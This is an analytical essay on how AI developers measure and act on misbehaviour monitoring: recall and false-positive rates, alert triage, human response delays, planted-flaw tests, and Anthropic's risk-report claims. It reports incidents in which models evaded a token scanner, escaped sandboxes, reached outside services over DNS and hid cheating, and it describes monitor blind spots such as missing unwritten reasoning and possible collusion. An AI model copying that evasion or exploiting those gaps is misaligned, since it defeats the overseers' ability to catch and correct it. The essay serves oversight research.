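Fifty false alarms a week is manageable, since reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about a day. But the number of false alarms grows with the traffic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of 481 million transcripts that found four incidents. A 0.1% false positive rate would have produced about 481,000 false alarms in that search.

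In the pilot, Anthropic's staff set the threshold so that the monitor flagged on the order of 10 actions in 50,000, or 0.02%, so they didn't have 50 flags to review each week. This threshold is about five times stricter than the 0.1% in the test, and the monitor would presumably miss some of the attacks it caught at 0.1%. The 50% figure therefore doesn't apply to the monitor as Anthropic used it. The true figure was probably lower, but the pilot doesn't give one.

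### Checking the units

This calculation assumes that the monitor scored about 50,000 actions, which is the most natural reading of the pilot. But the monitor ran on only 10% of code edits and commands. If 50,000 was the total before sampling, the monitor scored about 5,000 actions, and its ten flags would be 0.2% of them. The live threshold would then have been looser than the one in the test. A developer can prevent this confusion by publishing both the number of actions scored and the number flagged.

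It's also unclear whether the 50% is a share of whole attacks or of single actions. This matters because a long transcript gives the monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless 100-action transcripts. Recall per transcript and a false positive rate per action can't be combined until one is converted to the other's unit.

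The tests were also more favourable than live use in that Anthropic ran the monitor on every command and tool call in the test transcripts, but on only a sample in real sessions.

Real traffic provided a rough check of the monitors, which caught some cases of Claude doing something the user clearly hadn't intended but missed others, all of them benign as far as Anthropic knew. They also detected Claude weakening minor security settings, for example by turning off code-change signing on someone's laptop. METR thought the pilot's conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident, partly because Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of misaligned reasoning "instinctually" without this being obvious in the pilot's tests.

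### Better tests in 2026

Anthropic published much fuller results in its April 2026 update on Mythos Preview. Both of its after-the-fact monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.6 at the time. The table covers the monitor that reads both the prompt and the output. Anthropic first used a version that answered immediately, then switched to one that reasons in writing before answering.

| Test | Flagged by the immediate version | Flagged by the reasoning version |
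|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks written by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts chosen for recklessness or security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, agent reasoning in writing | 94% | 97% |
| MonitorBench Hard, a set of 20 difficult cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases after a long stretch of harmless work | 68% | 63% |
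| METR's medium-effort attack strategies | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| METR's best attack strategy | About 0% | About 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic (lower is better) | 0.3% | 1% |

The reasoning version did better on most of the tests, but it also flagged over three times as much ordinary traffic, so some of the improvement could come from flagging more of everything. To find out, Anthropic would have to adjust the two versions to flag the same share of ordinary traffic, then compare their recall.

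The results range from about 0% to 100%, so no single recall figure describes this monitor. An average would depend mostly on how many hard cases the testers included. The rows that resemble what a current model would do are more useful. The researcher METR sent to attack Anthropic's monitoring came up with METR's best strategy. When a model wrote the attacks, with varying amounts of information about that strategy, the monitor caught 14 of 15 groups. This supports Anthropic's view that Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit the weakness unaided, but a later model might be able to.

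The monitor that reads only the output flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that Anthropic had selected for stealthiness. It flagged 72% of synthetic single-output attacks and 1.2% of ordinary traffic. In some of the cases it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it. Anthropic would still like to catch these cases, but missing them is less serious than missing a harmful action the model took.

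Anthropic's best guess was that the monitoring catches most kinds of harm a coding agent could do, except strategic sandbagging.

These figures may not apply to later monitors, so changing the monitor's model is reason enough to repeat the tests. By August, the fuller monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to the security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

### One attempt or several

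A monitor with 50% recall has about a 97% chance of flagging at least one of five independent attempts. But attempts by the same model may be similar, so a monitor that misses the first may miss the rest.

Anthropic argued in April that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, it would probably do so more than once. Suppose a model has the same small probability of attacking at each of many opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is highest, at about 37%, when the model attacks once on average. So the chance that the model either never attacks or attacks more than once is at least about 63%.

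The calculation is correct, but it doesn't establish what Anthropic needs. More than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. If the model has attacked at all, there is a 58% chance that it attacked only once. If only one attack is expected in every ten such periods, that chance rises to about 95%. Anthropic reasonably points out that a model is unlikely to tune its attack rate perfectly, but a failure can also be rare by accident. For rare failures, the assessment should use the recall for a single attempt.

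### From a flag to a human reader

Not every flag from the monitor reaches a person. At Anthropic, a second stage filters out common kinds of false alarm. In April, this filtering removed 95% of the fuller monitor's flags. The second stage then summarises and ranks the remaining flags for researchers to read.

These filters can discard real attacks. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through every filter and reach human review. The difference could be large. If a company monitors 60% of its activity, the monitor flags 90% of attacks, and 80% of those flags get past the filters, people will see about 43% of attacks:

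0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.43

The company could truthfully advertise 90% while fewer than half of the attacks reached anyone.

GovAI's criticism is mostly right, though Anthropic published one small test of the second stage. The company's staff inserted the five transcripts from its internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and four made it through that stage. With only five transcripts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Anthropic hadn't run a similar test for flags from its output-only monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without checking the effect on recall.

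The second stage needs its own test because it can fail to pass on incidents that the monitor flags. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the pipeline, probably because the second stage concentrates on the most dangerous pathways. The pipeline did bring up several of the most important dangerous actions from Mythos Preview's internal use, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed.

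GovAI makes five recommendations to developers:

1. Report the share of model output that monitors read, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the share of those that reviewers escalate.
4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make the synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks a model might carry out.

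The second would be the most valuable addition to Anthropic's figures and would take little work. About 60 attacks planted in real traffic would be enough to measure an 80% success rate to within 10 percentage points. The third and fourth depend on the people who handle alerts.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's monitoring also has several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists them in order:

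- **Layer 0: activation probes.** Probes of this kind are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it works, not the text it produces.
- **Layer 1: a model-based reviewer.**
- **Layer 2: an investigative agent.**
- **Layer 3: automated investigation.**
- **Human response.**

Layered monitoring can save a lot of money when a cheap check decides which sessions get an expensive one. But a later layer can't catch anything that an earlier one filtered out. If the first layer sends 70% of attacks to the next, the whole system catches at most 70%, even if every later layer is perfect. Developers who use layers should therefore publish recall for each layer as well as for the whole system.

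OpenAI tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people deliberately attack the system (red-teaming). OpenAI's December post *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists deployment simulation among the company's methods for studying how models behave.

These tests make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only harm that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks can include harm that has never happened, but they may be easier to spot than real attacks. Audits can find unexpected problems in current traffic, although a random sample will rarely contain anything serious.

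OpenAI reported earlier that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This figure has the same problem as recorded incidents. GovAI objects that it is little evidence of the monitor's performance if employees only notice obvious misbehaviour. A perfect score on obvious cases rules out a badly broken monitor, but it shouldn't count as an estimate of recall for sabotage, which a model would try to hide.

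Developers also have to avoid training models to evade their monitors. If training punishes a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of avoiding harm. The monitor would then catch a smaller share of the new model's harmful actions, even though its recall on the old test transcripts stayed the same. In the pilot, Anthropic said it didn't directly train models against the monitors it described. When Anthropic later added a blocking classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. An assessor should ask whether any monitor's output feeds into training, and check the training code as well as the policy.

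### Models that monitor their relatives

In the pilot, the monitor for Claude Code was usually the same model as the agent it was watching. Like the automated code reviewer, it could share the agent's faults or, in the worst case, deliberately fail to flag harmful actions by a copy of itself.

Anthropic checked that these monitors caught synthetic attacks roughly as well as a weaker model did. This makes gross leniency unlikely but doesn't entirely rule it out, because one would normally expect a more capable monitor to do better.

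Using an older model as the monitor reduces the chance that it will deliberately cooperate with the model it monitors, though it may not understand everything a newer model does. In April, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview. Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude models were covering for each other in training and testing. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by keyword rather than by a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign that a model had deliberately tampered with scores.

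Separately, Anthropic put Mythos Preview in situations where a misaligned monitor might want to overlook another copy's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. This second test is weaker evidence than the manual reading because it was small, a model wrote the scenarios, they probably weren't very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading. The most convincing part of the manual reading is the part where no model helped choose the transcripts.

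Two monitors can make the same mistakes even if they aren't deliberately cooperating. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 synthetic attacks. If their misses are unrelated, about four attacks will get past both. If 18 get past both, the second monitor catches only two attacks that the first missed. A developer can measure this overlap by running both monitors on the same attacks. A monitor from a different company would be worth including, since models that share training data and methods probably share more of their mistakes.

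### When a test looks like a test

Evaluation awareness can make recall look too high in two ways. The model playing the attacker may attack badly on purpose, and the monitor may flag artificial transcripts more readily than real work.

Anthropic's recent models often seem to notice when they are being tested. In the company's behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

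These audits measure a model's tendencies rather than a monitor's recall, so the 43% can't be used to correct the recall figures. It does suggest that developers who have a recent model write attacks should check whether the attacks reflect its full ability. People can also write some of the attacks, as Anthropic and METR have done, or start from real transcripts and change only the harmful step.

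Staff can also check whether the monitor is reacting to the artificiality of synthetic attacks by making a harmless version of each one, identical except that the agent acts honestly. If the monitor flags 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless versions, it is probably responding to the harm. If it flags 60% of the harmless versions, much of its apparent recall comes from recognising fake transcripts.

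### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Even a careful recall figure can go out of date, because it depends on the model being monitored as well as the monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from UK AISI, defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

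So far, models have needed to write out their reasoning to do anything difficult. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Bengio, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety because a monitor can look for the intent to misbehave in the text, although it will miss some cases.

In the pilot's SHADE-Arena results, the benefit of letting the monitor read a model's written reasoning varied between models. Without written reasoning, Opus 4 completed the harmful task unnoticed in 17% of attempts. When it reasoned in writing and the monitor could read the reasoning, the rate fell to zero. For its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, the rate was 11% in both conditions.

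Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best result among models UK AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

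UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

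The 45% isn't the monitor's miss rate, since some of the other attempts may have failed without an alert. But the change is large, and a developer that reuses last year's recall figure for a model like this could be badly wrong. The monitor still caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions, so monitoring is still useful against such attacks.

Developers should repeat their synthetic attacks with each new model in the attacker's role. It would help to run the monitor twice on every attack, once with the agent's written reasoning and once with only its actions. If recall is 95% with the reasoning and 60% without it, the developer knows how much protection it would lose if the model stopped writing its plans down.

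## Checking what people do after an alert

In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The agent kept running for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. Pistillo and colleagues quote these timings from OpenAI's account.

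A recall test would count this as a success. But about 90% of the delay came after someone had started reading, so a faster monitor would hardly have helped.

### From the alert to disclosure

An assessor can follow an alert through seven steps and ask for a record at each one.

| Step | What must exist | Record that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alert | A delivery route that agents can't edit or mute | A daily test alert, with the time each one arrived |
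| Sort it | A named owner for the sorting rules, and a severity level at which someone gets paged | A sample of dismissed alerts that a second person reread |
| Read it | A reviewer on duty, including at night and at weekends | The rota, and the time of first reading for each alert |
| Escalate it | A named person who can stop a model, and a deputy | A past escalation, with the time that person answered |
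| Act | Permission to pause an agent without asking the project's owner | A timed drill in which the person on duty stopped a harmless agent |
| Investigate | Logs that survive the stop, and an investigator from outside the team | A past case file that someone else can reopen and follow |
| Disclose | A list of who has to be told, and by when | A dated decision for each serious incident, including decisions not to disclose |

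The daily test alert matters because a quiet channel can mean either that nothing is wrong or that alerts have stopped arriving. The second possibility is realistic, since Pistillo and colleagues point out that OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled.

Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence if it wipes the agent's computing environment, which may hold files that show what the agent was doing. It's safer to pause the agent, save a copy of the environment and then shut it down, unless the harm is still spreading.

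After its hacking incidents, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when. Writing the criteria in advance is useful because staff deciding during an incident have reasons to call it minor.

### What Anthropic has reported

The "Response" passage in Anthropic's pilot is two short paragraphs long. It explains how staff decide whether to investigate strange behaviour, and gives a task force on reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training) as an example of a well-staffed effort. It omits response times, who could stop a model, and who was on duty at weekends.

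Later reports give more information, but mainly about the number of alerts. The last flag count comes from a separate Anthropic publication and covers only the company's most-used internal platform.

| | Pilot, summer 2025 | Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per week | About 10 | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| Read by a person per week | About 10 | About 20, plus AI summaries | About 50 |
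| Time to human review | Not given | Not given | Almost always within a week |
| Tests of the human stage | None described | Follow-up investigations not evaluated | No extensive evaluation |

A person read roughly every flag in the pilot, but only one in 500 in February and one in 2,000 by August. Anthropic now flags far more traffic and uses other models to discard the false alarms, so oversight isn't necessarily worse. But a model now makes nearly every decision to dismiss an alert.

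In February, Anthropic expected its follow-up investigations to catch blatant misalignment, and didn't think Opus 4.6 could talk its way out of being caught. It was less sure about subtle cases "where there isn't a smoking gun", which are a large part of what a sabotage assessment is about.

The August figure is the first measure of speed, and it's a weak one. It covers the time from the transcript's creation to the human review, so it leaves out the time needed to fix anything. Reviews happen within a few days when a model is newly deployed, which is sensible but still slow for an agent that can do a lot of damage in an hour.

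### OpenAI's human response stage

OpenAI aims to be much faster. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's publications that its monitor checks a conversation within about 30 minutes of the conversation ending, then alerts a person if something looks wrong. That person should either quickly dismiss the alert as a false alarm or pause the agent within 30 minutes.

If all this works, a harmful act at the end of a session leads to a pause within about an hour. But if the act comes in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the monitor might not read it for another nine hours. Long-running agents therefore need a monitor that reads the session while it is still running, which OpenAI has since built for at least one model.

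After the review began, the DNS incident took five times as long as the 30-minute target. The target may be newer than the incident, so this doesn't prove that staff broke a rule, but it does show why an assessor should ask for the actual times as well as the target.

OpenAI's figures from March 2026 imply that it escalated between 10 and 100 of every million internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, people read at most about one in a million. The two companies may count sessions differently, but OpenAI seems to escalate a considerably larger share.

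Neither rate is a good measure of safety, because a low rate could mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the threshold is too high and reviewers never see the bad cases. In March, OpenAI still listed reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

### Measuring the delay

Pistillo and colleagues propose that developers report how long it takes people to review and fix a problem, as the sum of three delays:

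total delay = (action to flag) + (flag to review) + (review to repair)

Splitting it up helps because delays occur at different stages in different incidents. In the DNS case, the delay was in the last part. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained this within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks. People were responsible for this misuse, but a slow alert would be just as harmful if a model had taken the key.

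The hacking incidents during Anthropic's evaluations showed the same weakness. Rep. Casar's office complained that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

The measure would be more useful if the last delay were split in two at the point when someone stops the agent, since stopping the harm is usually more urgent than repairing it. Developers should also publish the slowest cases and show nights and weekends separately, because the median can be 20 minutes even if there is a three-day wait every weekend.

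The measure also omits acts that nobody notices, because they have no recorded delay. A developer whose monitors catch only obvious misbehaviour could therefore report very short delays.

### An alert on a Friday evening

In this invented example, the monitor works well and the company has no weekend cover.

| Time | Event | Time since the act |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:10 | An agent changes shared code so that it skips a security check | 0 |
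| Friday 18:20 | The monitor flags the change | 10 minutes |
| Monday 09:30 | A researcher opens the queue and reads the alert | 63 hours 20 minutes |
| Monday 11:00 | The researcher reaches the only manager who can stop the agent | 64 hours 50 minutes |
| Monday 11:40 | The manager stops it | 65 hours 30 minutes |
| Monday 16:00 | Engineers have reversed the change and checked what used it | 69 hours 50 minutes |

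The three delays are 10 minutes, 63 hours 10 minutes, and 6 hours 30 minutes. An instant monitor would have saved 10 minutes. A reviewer who read the queue at 09:30 on Saturday would have saved two days, if they could also stop the agent or reach someone who could. The 90 minutes spent finding the manager is a separate fault, which a deputy or a standing permission to pause the agent would fix.

### Harm that can't be undone

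The bad code change in this example is mostly reversible. Engineers can restore the old version on Monday, but they also have to find out whether anyone exploited the missing check over the weekend. The longer the change stays in place, the more work other people build on it.

Suppose the agent had instead started copying the model's weights out at 18:10. With the earlier example of a 2-terabyte copy and a limit of 10 megabytes per second, the transfer would finish at about 01:45 on Monday, nearly eight hours before anyone read the alert, and no one could undo it. If the limit were 5 megabytes per second, the manager would stop the transfer on Monday with just under 60% of the file copied.

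So each pathway has its own deadline, and the developer should compare it with the slowest response it can realistically expect:

time from the act to the stop < time until the harm becomes permanent

The response in the example meets the deadline for stolen weights if the limit is 5 megabytes, but not if it is 10. The deadline is close to zero for a short confidential document posted on the public internet. No on-call rota can meet that, so the assessment should rely only on controls that block the post beforehand.

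OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mild real case, in which an internal model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the post, including one produced by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

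Little harm resulted because the post disclosed only a better method for training a small model. Staff could remove the post, but they could not undo the disclosure. An assessor who is told that an incident was "contained" should ask whether the information itself was contained or only the post was removed.

### Planting flaws to test the reviewers

Pistillo and colleagues' other proposed measure is the share of planted flaws, such as code changes with a backdoor, that neither monitors nor people catch. Staff place the flaws across all agent activity, including the parts that no monitor reads.

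Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. Its monitors and filters send 43 of them to human reviewers, who recognise 32 and dismiss 11 as false alarms. Colleagues doing ordinary code review spot another 8 that never reached the reviewers. In total, people catch 40 of the 100, so the miss rate is 60%. The company has more to gain by starting with the 49 flaws that got past both the monitoring system and the colleagues, because perfect reviewers would catch only 11 more.

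Other industries already do this. US airport security inserts fake weapons into screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't. At AI developers, the tests have mostly been of automated systems. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo and colleagues work, has planted failures in real agent sessions to test automated reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI. No one has published a similar test of the people who read the alerts.

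A test with planted flaws would probably overstate how well reviewers usually perform, because they pay more attention when they suspect a test. Staff can reduce this effect by planting the flaws at a low rate over several months and not telling reviewers which weeks are involved.

If real attacks are very rare, almost every convincing alert will be planted, and reviewers may learn to assume that the next one is too. They should have to treat each alert as real until the person running the test says otherwise, and that person has to be reachable at any hour. The planted flaws must be harmless, and someone needs a complete list to remove them afterwards.

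Reviewers have to act on a flaw as well as recognise it, so a better test continues until the reviewer has paused a harmless agent. At least one run takes place on a Saturday night. This test would produce both proposed measures at once.

### Too many alerts

A surge of alerts can overwhelm a small team. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could read only 50 a week, reading them all would take 100 weeks. They suggest that governments could treat a growing delay as a sign that a company is losing control.

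The calculation is a bit too pessimistic. Reviewers could work faster in an emergency, as the paper acknowledges, and 5,000 alerts from one incident may well have a single cause. A reviewer who reads ten of them might learn enough to pause every agent involved before investigating the rest. But this works only if the alerts are grouped by agent and task, and if the reviewer has permission to pause a whole group. An assessor can test this by releasing a few hundred related alerts at once.

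When there are more alerts than people can handle, developers will be tempted to let models close alerts or stop jobs themselves. Letting a model pause another model is fairly safe because the worst result is usually lost work, but letting it dismiss alerts is riskier. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report separately how many flags AI agents resolve without a person.

AI summaries also influence how people judge the alerts they do read. In a trial of how AI agents affect experts' research decisions, people chose the option their agent had been covertly told to favour in 86% of cases. Sorting alerts is a different task, but a reviewer who sees only a summary has even less chance of noticing what it leaves out. For serious alerts, the reviewer should open the transcript before the summary.

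### Pressure to keep working

People also hesitate to stop an agent because stopping it delays the work. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so every extra check adds to an existing delay. The person deciding whether to stop the agent may also be responsible for finishing the work on time.

OpenAI's response to its misbehaving internal model shows that a company can accept the drawbacks of acting on an alert. Besides the GitHub post, the model had tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the first attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when the program ran, and wrote openly that it did this to get around the scanner.

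OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session. It then restored limited access. In July, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

The withdrawal is good evidence that someone at OpenAI had the authority to stop a model and was willing to use it. OpenAI doesn't say how long the model had been misbehaving before the pause, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how quickly the company acted. OpenAI also doesn't say who made the decision. thezvi complains that OpenAI never explained why its earlier monitoring had caught the problem only after it happened.

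The token incident suggests that when a control blocks an action, the block itself should count as an alert, because otherwise the model can keep trying. thezvi would go further and permanently lock out a model that keeps trying to get around its restrictions, as an employer would with a person. That's probably too strict for every clumsy workaround, but ending the session after a second attempt would have very little downside.

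OpenAI's new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users know the task best and can quickly recognise a false alarm. But they also want their results. OpenAI has been adjusting the monitor to interrupt them less. An assessor should find out how often users resume a paused session, and have someone else review a sample of those decisions. A person outside the project should decide whether to continue after the most serious alerts.

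In August, OpenAI also paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons, the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum". At Anthropic, some high-risk training environments were still paused at the end of August, awaiting manual review.

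Chief executives made or backed these decisions after serious incidents. A junior researcher looking at one ambiguous alert at 2 a.m. is in a much weaker position, and needs written permission to pause the agent first and explain later. If one serious-looking alert in 20 is real and each pause lasts half an hour, the company loses ten hours of agent time for every real case it stops, a small loss compared with most of the harms on the list of pathways.

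The best record to ask for is a list of past pauses, including mistaken ones. If the list has no mistaken pauses, staff are probably waiting until they are certain before they pause anything. It's also worth asking the people who paused by mistake what happened to them afterwards.

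## Turning the findings into a safety claim

By this stage a developer has a long list of separate findings about its safeguards. For example, it may have found that its sandbox contained the model, but that its monitor missed half of a set of attacks and no one reads alerts on Sundays. Before it can claim anything about the risk of catastrophe, it has to combine these findings with what it knows about the model's abilities and behaviour, taking one pathway to catastrophe at a time.

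In the pilot, Anthropic considered four sources of reassurance for each pathway: the model's limited abilities, its lack of motive, the company's ability to detect and respond, and any factors specific to that pathway. Anthropic was most reassured about plans that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, and less reassured about harm a model could do in a single act.

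### A code backdoor, worked through

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model is leaving security holes in production code. These findings are invented:

- **Review:** code reviewers stopped 16 of 20 planted flaws, or 80%.
- **Monitoring:** monitors read 20% of the relevant actions and flag half of the attacks they read, so they catch 10%.
- **Ability:** in tests, the model can write a flaw that reviewers miss, but it usually mentions the plan in its written reasoning.
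- **Behaviour:** in three months of use, staff have found no backdoor.

If the reviewers and the monitor miss flaws independently, 18% of backdoors get past both:

0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

That is too many for the company to say its safeguards would stop a single backdoor, so it has to rely mainly on the model being unlikely to try to insert one.

The safeguards still make the clean record more informative. If the model had planted two backdoors in those three months, the chance of missing both would be about 3% (0.18 × 0.18), so the company can be fairly confident that the model planted at most one. With the monitor but no code review, the model would have to plant 33 backdoors before the chance of missing them all fell that low.

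The ability finding affects both conclusions. A model that stopped mentioning its plans would probably get past the monitor more often, so three months without a detected attempt would be weaker evidence that it hadn't tried sabotage.

### The argument of the August 2026 report

In August, Anthropic combined its evidence on Mythos 5 and Model 2 in a more general way. It uses "misalignment" to describe a single computation by a model in a given context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles. A computation can be misaligned even if nobody can observe it.

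The risk is then the expected catastrophic harm from all such computations, after mitigation. Anthropic deals separately with harm outside its eight pathways and with misalignment that someone creates on purpose. It divides the rest into three parts:

- **Known** misalignment is the kind Anthropic has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples.
- **Unknown and pervasive** misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it.
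- **Unknown and context-dependent** misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for the tests to miss.

The two unknown parts include only severe misalignment, meaning the kind that could contribute to one of the pathways. Anthropic uses the same formula for each part, then adds the three results:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated

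| Part | Chance that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with expected harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition and useful only if someone can measure the factors. That's fair, but it does help to show which missing figure matters most. Put harm on an invented scale where 100 is the worst outcome:

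- Known: 100% × 0.1 × 20% = 0.02
- Unknown, pervasive: 2% × 100 × 40% = 0.8
- Unknown, context-dependent: 10% × 10 × 20% = 0.2

Here nearly 80% of the risk comes from pervasive misalignment, even though it is the least likely of the three. It is also the one whose expected harm Anthropic doesn't rate.

These are the eight claims, slightly reworded:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
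2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low. Anthropic is less confident of this than of Claim 3.
5. Anthropic is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment.
6. Anthropic is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
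7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The evidence for Claim 2 was incomplete when the report came out, because Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the August incident in which Mythos 5 acted without authorisation during UK AISI's tests. Ten weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that in nine of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. This doesn't refute Claim 2, which is about catastrophic harm, but about a fifth of the runs is a lot to leave out of an assessment of known misbehaviour.

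For Claim 3, Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence. It saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When it deliberately trained models to misbehave broadly, the misbehavior wasn't subtle. It doubts that its actual training produced misalignment that would appear only after deployment. Its alignment tests also found no pervasive misalignment. Anthropic thinks each of these makes pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely".

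Combining several weak arguments like this is reasonable as long as they can fail independently. But the arguments from earlier models and from the alignment tests both assume that Anthropic would have noticed the problem, so they could fail together. Anthropic also became less confident in the argument from deliberate training after the Hugging Face breach.

Claim 4 is harder to support because tests for context-dependent misalignment may miss the context that triggers it. Anthropic relies partly on the argument that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe. thezvi points out that the triggering context could simply be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it.

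In an experiment described in the August report, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores, by cheating if necessary. When they presented a task as a test for cheating, the model cheated much less, often reasoning that passing the test required restraint. When they told it that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. In settings with nothing like a score or a grader, it still seemed fairly well aligned.

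### Why so much rests on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. Claim 1 doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for problems and didn't find them.

Suppose a developer starts with a 10% suspicion that its model is pervasively misaligned. An aligned model always passes its tests, and a misaligned one that can't hide fails 95% of the time. After a pass, the developer's suspicion should fall to about 0.6%:

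(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.006

If the model is good at hiding, the same tests might expose it only 20% of the time, and the same results would lower the suspicion only to about 8%.

Monitoring also depends on Claim 1. If that claim is false, Anthropic may have underestimated known misbehaviour, missed other kinds, and overestimated its chances of catching a sabotage attempt. thezvi notes that Anthropic accepts this, and adds that many of the other claims would fail too if Claim 1 were false.

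The evidence for Claim 1 is that the models do badly in tests of covert skills. In April, Anthropic grouped these skills into opaque reasoning (thinking a problem through without writing it down), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. But a model very good at hiding its abilities might do badly in these tests on purpose.

Anthropic considered a version of this problem in the pilot, for Opus 4's general reliability. It gave three reasons to think that the model wasn't faking its mistakes:

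- Anthropic had trained it hard to be reliable, and it's difficult to keep underperforming throughout such training.
- Its unreliability limited how widely Anthropic used it and how much access it got, so faking would defeat most of the purposes a scheming model might have.
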